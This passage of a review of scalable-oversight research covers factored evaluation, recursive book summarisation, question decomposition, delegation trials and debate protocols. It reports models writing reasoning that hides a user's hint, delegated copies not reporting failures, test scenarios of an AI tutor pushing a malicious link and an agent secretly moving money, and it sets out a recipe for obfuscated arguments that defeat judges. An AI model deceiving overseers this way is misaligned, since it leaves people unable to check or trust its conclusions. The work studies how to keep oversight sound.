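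True claims, by contrast, failed mainly because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, so the expert could not build a convincing small tree from it. This happened in six of the 12 cases. One review praised a film without saying that it was good. A typical paragraph describes what its heroine, Ruth, has to put up with: she looks after an old racist at a nursing home, she gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is warm about the film, but no single sentence says much about the film's quality, so an expert who picks out two or three of them as evidence gets a list of annoying incidents.

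Ought expected larger trees to help in cases like this. They might, if an expert can make a subclaim about what the paragraph does and defend it. But each quotation would still be weak evidence by itself, so an evaluator who sees only one would be right not to be convinced by it.

Up to eight of the 21 apparent mistakes could reflect a doubtful answer key. Ought thought that the truth of the root claim was ambiguous in five of the 12 failures, and that the claim was not necessarily false in three of the nine wrong acceptances. This makes the process's real accuracy hard to determine.

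The claims in the experiment were also unusually well suited to it. Ought's employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew what the experiment was for, and were told to choose claims that a two-layer tree would support best. An argument that needs several stages of inference from the evidence would be a harder test. Many participants also judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and left out answers from people who said it had affected them.

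Ought hoped to show later that five-layer trees could settle more claims than two-layer trees, and that the method could handle whole collections of books. But Ought had already ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

### Book summaries built from passages

OpenAI tried a related idea on a much larger scale. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels without requiring the people who supervised the training to read them. A person needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one piece of the divided task took.

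A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. With each passage, the model also received summaries of the earlier text. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and the model learned from both. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting. They left out distillation, so no single model learned to go straight from a book to its summary.

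The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also received these scores. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

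An error can enter the process when the model summarizes a passage without its context. In a scene in *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person comparing summaries of that passage might not have noticed the mistake either. At the next level, people judged a summary only against the summaries it was made from, so they would have treated the marriage proposal as a fact about the book.

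Errors like this added up. Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the work at any single level. Wu and colleagues thought it might help to let the person at a higher level consult the original text when something looked odd. They did not try this because the model could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and the change would have complicated the work.

Their other worry is harder to address. Suppose resentment between two characters builds up through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the people and models working from those summaries miss the resentment, although it may be one of the book's main themes. Ought had the same trouble with the review about Ruth. In mystery novels, a detail may also seem unimportant until a much later chapter explains it.

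Training on the higher levels did not help much. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book and the summary made from them did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. These results are discouraging for iterated amplification, which depends on improvement continuing as the questions get larger. But Wu and colleagues improvised much of the training schedule and did not investigate the cause thoroughly.

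Dividing the task reduced the human time that supervision required. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 examples and comparisons. In the same amount of human time, they could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 complete books. The tree of summaries also let a person trace a suspicious statement back to the passage it came from.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

Splitting can also make it easier to see how a model reached its answer. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the answer, but often it isn't. A model may choose an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a plausible argument that never mentions the hint.

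*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chain of thought with two methods that use subquestions. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, a model might first ask when each band formed. In one method, the model asked and answered its subquestions in a single piece of text. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without access to the original question, and then drew on those answers to respond to the original question. The model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

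| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a planted mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

If a model uses its reasoning, a mistake planted in that reasoning should change the final answer. With ordinary chain of thought it rarely did, which means much of the reasoning didn't affect the answer. Answering each subquestion in a separate context also gave the best protection against a misleading hint, probably because the copies answering the subquestions weren't given the hint. Subquestions alone weren't enough, since answering them all in one context gave the least protection.

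Separating the parts lowered accuracy by about four points. The separated version scored only two points higher than a model that was given worked examples and answered without writing any reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful reply, and then repeated it.

Relying on the written steps also makes the model less accurate when a step is wrong. The model that changed its answer after a planted mistake would presumably have done the same after its own mistake. An overseer may find the lost accuracy acceptable, because a flaw that affects the answer is at least visible in the text. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether people could find such flaws.

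### People filling in a model's gaps

By 2026, models were better than most people at many of the tasks in these trials, so the question became whether people could help with the parts that were difficult for a model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and more than 420 non-experts recruited online. On their main test, the model got 69% of questions right and the people got 50%.

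In one part of the study, Xu and colleagues used only questions where the model had little confidence in its overall answer. The model split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered each one, and stated how confident it was. It flagged subtasks with a confidence below 80%, about one in five, for a person to answer. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

Unlike Ought's evaluators, the participants saw the full list of subtasks. The trial therefore tested dividing the work, but not whether people can judge a part without seeing the rest.

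The results look very different from one kind of question to another. These are the numbers of correct answers, with the majority answer counting when several people had answered the same question:

| Questions | Number | People alone | Split between model and people | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
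| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception detection (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues report gains over unassisted people of 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows that these gains amount to only two, four and two questions, respectively. On QuALITY, the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks and did no better than it had without them, so the improvement came from letting the model do nearly all the work.

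FACTS Search is the most convincing success, because the combination beat both the people and the model. Its questions typically required several facts, as in asking who had joined a certain council in a year when two other things happened. The model was unsure about nearly half the subtasks, and people could look each of them up separately. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam were also questions people could approach by searching, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about textiles.

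When deception-detection questions were split into subtasks, accuracy fell to zero on all 17 questions, according to the paper's detailed results, although its summary gives the change as zero points. In one question, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this question into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was being deceptive.

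The same thing happened with an AI agent that secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered them all confidently, and sent none to people. Each answer about the spreadsheet could have been right, but the subtasks left out the question people wanted answered, so working on them more carefully would not have answered it.

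People had been quite good at detecting deception when they saw everything. On the Hidden Agenda deception set, they did slightly better than the model across the full test, 83% to 82%. They noticed the kind of manipulation people use on each other. The model's confidence didn't show where people could help, because on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

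Splitting also failed on GPQA Diamond, where many questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. Sometimes the model answered every subtask confidently but got one wrong, and it could not detect the error when it combined the answers. The people's six correct answers may overstate their ability, because the right answer was always listed first and participants chose the first option unusually often. On some BIG-Bench logic puzzles, the model wrote subtasks for translating the clues into symbols but none for solving the puzzle.

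On all 122 questions, the split version did worse than the people or the model working alone. Using it only where the model seemed unsure, and otherwise keeping the model's own answer, raised accuracy on the full test of 952 questions by at most 0.3 points. The study was too small to distinguish that gain from zero. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of task it is splitting, so that for deception it would check whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of the conversation fits its stated goal.

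### Delegated web searches

The trials so far might have failed because their tasks were hard to divide. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that were very easy to divide, because no item depended on any other. A typical task was to give the release years of five books. The others covered the ages of Nobel Prize winners, the economic growth of several countries, and the launch years of products.

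Stojanovska and colleagues compared a single model that searched the web for every item with one that had to pass each item to a fresh copy of itself, which searched and sent back only its final answer. They tested four models on four kinds of question, about both older and recent facts, which gave 32 comparisons. Delegation was worse in 21, better in 10 and equal in one. Letting the model decide when to delegate was no improvement, with 22 worse, 7 better and 3 equal.

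For older facts, which the models might already know, average accuracy was 77% with or without delegation. For facts more recent than their training data, it was 75% for a single model and 66% with delegation. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures fell from 89% to 35% with delegation.

One cause was that the delegating model changed the question. When asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its copy to find the release year of a song with the same title by the band Lord Huron. The copy correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about recent books, it often added a guess about what kind of work the title referred to, and only 6% of those guesses were right. A single model can make the same mistake in a search, but it still has the original question and the search results that contradict its guess.

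Copies also often failed to report that they could not open a web page, and the delegating model might then send another copy to the same page. On items where a website had refused access, single models got 73% right, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. Sometimes a copy found the right answer and the delegating model overruled it. One copy correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the delegating model confidently dated it to 2022.

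When Stojanovska and colleagues told the copies to report pages they could not open, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures rose from 35% to 44%, still less than half its accuracy when working alone. The same instruction lowered another OpenAI model's accuracy from 73% to 64%. Sending back the full record of each search would preserve more information, but the delegating model would then have to read it all, which delegation was meant to avoid.

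Compulsory delegation did help Qwen, the smallest of the four models, in six of its eight comparisons, by up to 25 points. All four were trained on data from July 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be better at briefing each other.

### What the better results had in common

In most of these trials, people or models working on the whole task did at least as well as those who shared it. Sharing the task clearly did better only on FACTS Search, two questions from Humanity's Last Exam and about a third of the web-search comparisons. The more dependable benefits were that Wu and colleagues could collect far more feedback, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues got reasoning more closely connected to the model's answers. These benefits may justify splitting a task that nobody can do whole, but they are not evidence that splitting makes judgements more accurate.

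The parts that worked were ones evaluators could answer without knowing what they were for, such as whether a number is prime or what year a band formed. The worst parts were ones whose meaning depended on something outside them, such as a request for someone's hand, a remark about brats, or a friendly chat about weeds. Evaluators can handle those parts competently and still produce a wrong verdict.

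But self-contained pieces aren't enough. The questions about the release years of five books were completely separate, yet the results suffered because models rewrote the questions and left out failures when they reported back. The method worked in the computing problems of 2018 and the million-move puzzle, where researchers had fixed in advance how to split the task and what each piece would contain. In both of the 2026 trials, models had to write the pieces themselves and sometimes asked the wrong thing, which is hard to notice for people who see only the pieces.

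## Arguments whose flaw no single check reveals

In most of the trials described so far, nobody was trying to deceive the evaluators. Ought's experts were an exception, since about half of their trees argued for false claims. But the average tree had only about four steps, so a patient person could have checked them all. A model could write an argument with a thousand steps, designed to get people to accept a false conclusion.

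Bad arguments can also get through without any such intention, because training on evaluators' approval rewards flawed arguments whenever the evaluators can't find the flaws. The model may not be able to find them either. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. Bowkis and colleagues add that AIs doing research may make mistakes no person would make, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, where the model taking the test can see it. Reviewers used to human mistakes may not think to look for these.

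### How the problem came up in debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they probably couldn't work out the answers themselves.

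At first, dishonest debaters could get away with being evasive, or with making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent this. For example, a debater could question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. But one tactic still worked after every change. The dishonest debater gave a long argument in which every step looked plausible, and the honest debater knew that some step had to be wrong but couldn't tell which. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

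In this recipe, the debater starts with a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest expert would say and give real support to the answer. The debater then defends both the subclaim and the step from it to the answer in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

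A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose F is false, and A is some claim with a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues for F in two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first step is wrong. If A is true, the second step is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one step is wrong, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which.

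The debater can then split each step again. To defend a step S, the debater picks another 50% claim, B, and argues for "B implies S" and for "if B implies S, then S is true". In logic, "B implies S" is false only when B is true and S is false. So if S is true, both new steps are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Every round doubles the number of steps but leaves only one of them false, so after ten rounds there is one false step among 1,024.

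### A thousand correct answers and a wrong verdict

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. One step is false, and nobody knows which. An evaluator who sees a single step should be 99.9% confident in it. If every evaluator reports this confidence, the argument passes the weakest-link rule at almost any threshold. But the conclusion is unsupported, because one of the steps is certainly false.

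Multiplying the answers gives 37%, which is also wrong. The chance that every step holds is zero, the lower limit in the formula given earlier, because no two steps can be false together and their chances of being false add up to 100%. This can't be seen from the evaluators' answers, which would be the same if each step had an independent 0.1% chance of being false. In that case, 37% would be correct.

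None of the evaluators has made a mistake, so asking five people about each step wouldn't help. Unlike with the misleading quotations about films, the problem isn't missing context, because an evaluator could read all 1,000 steps and still not know which one to reject.

In a debate, an honest debater can at least tell the judge that one of the steps is wrong, even without knowing which. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge hears the same speeches in both cases, and almost any step she checks will be correct.

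Suppose the debate ends with the judge checking one step of the flawed argument. The honest debater gives that step a 99.9% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says it is certain. If the judge picks whoever's estimate was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 999 times out of 1,000. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, which favours honesty on average. But nearly all of the honest debater's advantage comes from the rare debate in which the judge checks the false step.

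In a comment on the post, Barnes explained how the same problem could affect iterated amplification. The person dividing up a question might choose subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree could lead to a wrong answer, and people can't always tell it from a good one without checking all of it. Distillation would then train the next model to give the wrong answer directly.

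### Why an expert might not find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano also give an example about RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater could argue in two steps that it is prime, claiming first that it has no factor below some number X and then that it has none above X. The debater chooses X so that the two steps seem equally likely to be false. An honest opponent knows that at least one step is false, but if the opponent could reliably identify a false step, they would have a way to factor the number.

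Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that a proof about the test is much easier to check than a search for factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about arguments that look like ordinary expert reasoning.

An expert often knows that a conclusion is false for reasons unrelated to the argument in front of her. A physicist who receives a design for a perpetual motion machine with 300 moving parts knows that it can't work, because it would violate the conservation of energy. She might need weeks to find the error in the inventor's calculations, but she can convince a judge without finding it, because most people accept that energy is conserved. A transport economist who distrusts a forecast because she has seen dozens like it fail may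 also have a good reason for doubt, but she might have trouble turning her experience into an argument that a judge could check.

Barnes and Christiano thought this situation was common. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step. When honest debaters tried to write out full arguments, the arguments became very long. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on individual claims, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

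One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be no more than a feeling that a certain approach to a physics problem gets messy. She had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates therefore show that people can build obfuscated arguments, but not how often an expert new to one would fail to find its flaw.

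The earlier theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with real debaters, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with the resources they have.

### What random checks can catch

A judge who doesn't know where the flaw is can check steps at random. If she checks 50 of the 1,000 steps, she has a 5% chance of including the false one. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check 950. Finding nothing wrong in 50 steps is also weak evidence that the argument is sound. If half of all such arguments are sound, it raises the chance that this one is sound from 50% to about 51%.

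The judge's own mistakes make this worse. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If she checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, she has at least a 1/J chance of catching a bad schedule, however well a model defends it. More checks improve her chances, but each one also gives her another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Suppose our judge wrongly rejects a sound step 1% of the time, always recognises a false one, and rejects the argument if any check fails. With 50 checks, she would reject 39% of sound arguments and 43% of arguments with one false step, so her verdict would barely help to tell them apart.

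Random checking works much better when a false conclusion needs many false steps:

| False steps out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use this fact in *How to Avoid Debate* to design checks that need only one model and no opponent. Their method works for conclusions that would still hold if a small share of the answers behind them were wrong. If that share is ε, the number of human judgements needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε. But if a single wrong answer could change the conclusion, a person may have to check every answer.

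One proposal is to make conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should help with careless mistakes, but not with a flaw that nobody can see.

Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar conclusion about debate. They would trust an argument only if it was short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. They believed many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

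### Prover-estimator debate

In older versions of debate, the honest opponent has to choose a subclaim to attack, which is impossible to do well if the flaw could be anywhere. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removed this requirement. One model, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. They call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob, and the debate goes like this:

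1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The scoring rule compares Bob's first probability with the one that his new answers imply. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
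5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it was wrong in the other.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first probability. The stakes rise at each level, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

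Suppose Alice argues for a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the opposing model, knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He gives each subclaim 90% and adds that exactly one of them is false, which is consistent with his first answer. Alice has to pick a subclaim and bet against his 90%. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points once, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she bets that 90% is too high. Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw, because Alice doesn't know where it is either.

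Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. The first, completeness, is that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain average reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. The second, soundness, is that for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only limited extra computation and whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. Against this Bob, her expected reward falls as she gives more wrong answers. If Alice is trained against opponents who respond well to her, her best strategy is therefore to answer nearly all questions correctly.

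The soundness proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to train him. The proof's procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run it. The proof's upper limit on his size also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. A real Bob might be much smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

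Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, one reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, replied that the two models are supposed to be the same or very similar. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Another reader asked about human judges who tend to believe claims that sound positive. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem, because the bias could produce wrong answers even if people judged every part of an argument. But he thought researchers might find rules of debate that withstand some kinds of systematic error. He was particularly concerned about plans to use scalable oversight for AI safety research, since people like to believe a new safety scheme will work.

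### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the conclusion has at most a probability of

ρ × ε

of being wrong, however the errors are related. A low ρ means a stable argument.

Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 66 of 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which makes ρ about 4. To pretend the claim is false, Bob has to lower the probability of the supporting studies by about 26 percentage points on average. Alice can then pick one of these studies and win a substantial number of points.

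The thousand-step argument is unstable because a single false step ruins it, so its ρ is 1,000. Suppose that every step is true, but a dishonest Bob says that exactly one is false and he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice can prove that any step she picks is true, but Bob's probability was only 0.1 percentage points too low, so she wins almost nothing. The transit argument is much shorter but unstable for the same reason, because it needs the ridership, fare and cost figures all to be right.

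Prover-estimator debate prevents an obfuscated argument from winning, but a long, honest argument that depends on every step can't reliably win either. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. A developer using the protocol would have to do without any conclusion that the model could support only with an unstable argument.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but found the paper's title a bit misleading, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had asked how to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau, another researcher at the institute, thought the proof should still change many people's views of the problem. Both had a point, since the result makes rejecting suspicious arguments part of a reward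 system for training but doesn't recover the honest ones rejected with them.

One way to make an argument more stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. The writer of the transit plan could add a survey of commuters and figures from similar cities to the evidence from bus ridership. But the protocol's safety then also depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol has no way to check. If the evidence isn't independent, as with the ten papers that relied on one theory, the vote can make a false claim look well supported.

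Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can break them. Instability is a problem only when checking the whole argument would take too much work. Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about as unstable as an argument can be, but this didn't matter because a computer checked every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use debate for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

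### Can a better protocol avoid the need for stability?

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from there.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but most of the 99 do not, at least 17 of the 66 must be false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of catching a false one. After ten independent picks, his chance is about 95%. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false one could change the majority. Ten checks would find it only 20% of the time, so Bob should object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

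The savings are larger when an argument has several levels. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims and the argument is five levels deep, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, Bob has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie in each debate. About 3,000 debates would give him a 95% chance, which is still a lot for one question but far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims he would otherwise have to check.

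This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. The guarantees hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each model's best strategy whatever the other does. But the protocol works for exactly the same kind of argument. Li and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable for any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't use knowledge of how they reach their answers. If the best way to divide a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, the number of questions needed to find a flaw reliably is at least proportional to ρᵈ.

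If a claim can be supported only by a thousand-step chain, no rule for choosing which steps to check will solve this problem. But a model might find a more stable argument for the same claim. Alternatively, researchers might find a way to use what they know about human judgement, which Li and colleagues think progress on debate now requires.

### Few tests with trained models

Researchers have tested these ideas very little in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their study as the first to train language models in a complete version of prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and questions about long stories. Larger models replaced the human judge.

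Training didn't work. The smallest estimator was right about 60% of the time and did not clearly improve, and its prover's behaviour barely changed. The larger versions did not improve steadily either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to one another, and the estimator gave each a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not simply a result of using small models. They may be right that training won't necessarily find the honest strategies the theory describes, especially since the soundness proof gives no practical way to find a good estimator. But their models couldn't write sensible subclaims, so the experiment wasn't a fair test of models that can. The debates were also short, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation, so their results don't show whether the protocol prevents it.

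Zhang and colleagues told some models to defend wrong answers while other models questioned the defenders. In two such tests, the questioners rejected most of the wrong answers. This is mildly encouraging, but the defenders were following an instruction and had not been rewarded in training for finding arguments that the questioners couldn't refute.

Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. UK AISI was hoping to run more debates with people and to build sets of questions designed to expose the problem. Its paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what developers would need to rely on debate, and lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the missing pieces.

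Barnes wanted experiments to test whether well-trained judges who study each argument closely reach the right answer very reliably. She did not think a statistically significant improvement over a baseline was enough, because that goal encourages researchers to run many cheap, shallow debates. She also thought obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She said the honest debaters in her own physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

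## Whether many partial views can replace one person who understands the whole

In an obfuscated argument, every evaluator can be right about their own step and the verdict can still be wrong. Some critics of iterated amplification doubt more broadly that a group can master a hard subject if none of its members does, or that the members' good intentions would carry over to the group's conclusions. Much of this dispute took place in online posts and comments, and neither side has run the experiment that would settle it.

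### A team of copies

Christiano and colleagues rest their case on the modest assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. To judge a transit plan, she might ask some copies to compare costs, others to look for passengers the plan serves badly, and others to forecast use. She then gives their answers to another copy and asks it for a verdict, which should be better than the verdict of a copy without those answers. The inefficiency doesn't matter, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn.

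They compare this to managing staff, and think copies should be easier to manage. Extra staff are little use to a company when a job can't be divided into parts that run at the same time, but copies can take turns. The copies are also trained only to solve the problem they are given, so nobody has to deal with office politics or conflicting preferences. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these handicaps.

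A single round of improvement is plausible because a person who notices that splitting isn't helping can give the whole question to one copy, so she should rarely do worse than that copy would. But this isn't guaranteed. In the web-search trials, the models usually did worse with delegation when they were free to choose it.

The argument gives much weaker support for a long series of rounds. If every round adds 10%, then 25 rounds multiply performance by about eleven. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never passes 22%. We can't learn which pattern to expect from human organisations, because no company has ever replaced its staff with improved copies trained on its own output. Gains that shrank towards zero from round to round would be strong evidence against the method. In the book-summary experiment, training on the higher levels added little, which is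 a weak sign that gains may shrink.

### Counting primes without seeing them all

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are, offers a more ambitious reason for hope. Irving and colleagues imagine replacing the human judge with a program that can do only quick calculations. Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P. If someone hands it proposed answers to check, it can settle those in NP. If two perfect debaters argue in front of it for many rounds, it can settle any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. (A "reasonable" amount is one that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length.)

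A tree of small questions has the same reach in theory, as long as it isn't too deep. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. To count the primes up to 1,000, a person asks one helper about the numbers from 1 to 500 and another about 501 to 1,000, then adds their answers, 95 and 73, to get 168. Each helper halves his own range in the same way, and after about ten halvings each person at the bottom has a single number to test. Nobody does anything harder than adding two numbers or testing one, and nobody sees a list of primes. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 10³⁰ people at the bottom but only about 100 layers.

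So small views can sometimes add up to a large answer. But counting primes is an unusually convenient task, because everyone knows in advance how to split it and addition combines the parts perfectly. Irving and colleagues stress that the result is only an analogy, partly because it assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If each of the thousand people at the bottom of the prime tree were wrong one time in a thousand, the count would have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake.

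*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the assumption about computing power. It describes games in which the model arguing for the right answer has the higher expected score even if its computing time is limited. The theory still concerns formally defined questions with a definite yes-or-no answer, unlike "Is the ridership forecast credible?"

Amplification also needs someone to think of the right subquestions. In a debate, a powerful model finds the weak point because it is trained to win, whereas in the usual form of amplification a person, or a model that imitates her, has to find it. Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of choosing a holiday. If the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate needs only two moves, because one debater names a place and the other wins by naming a better one. An amplification tree has to run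 something like a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 destinations. They suggest closing the gap by training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make amplification more like debate.

People can sometimes judge a step without understanding it. Irving and colleagues give an example about "free functors", from an abstract branch of mathematics. A judge who has never heard of them can still follow the argument that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and they left open whether people could judge such steps reliably when a debater was trying to get them to accept a false one. If judges got worse at simple inferences as the words became less familiar, the analogy with a tireless program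 would be a poor guide to what people can do.

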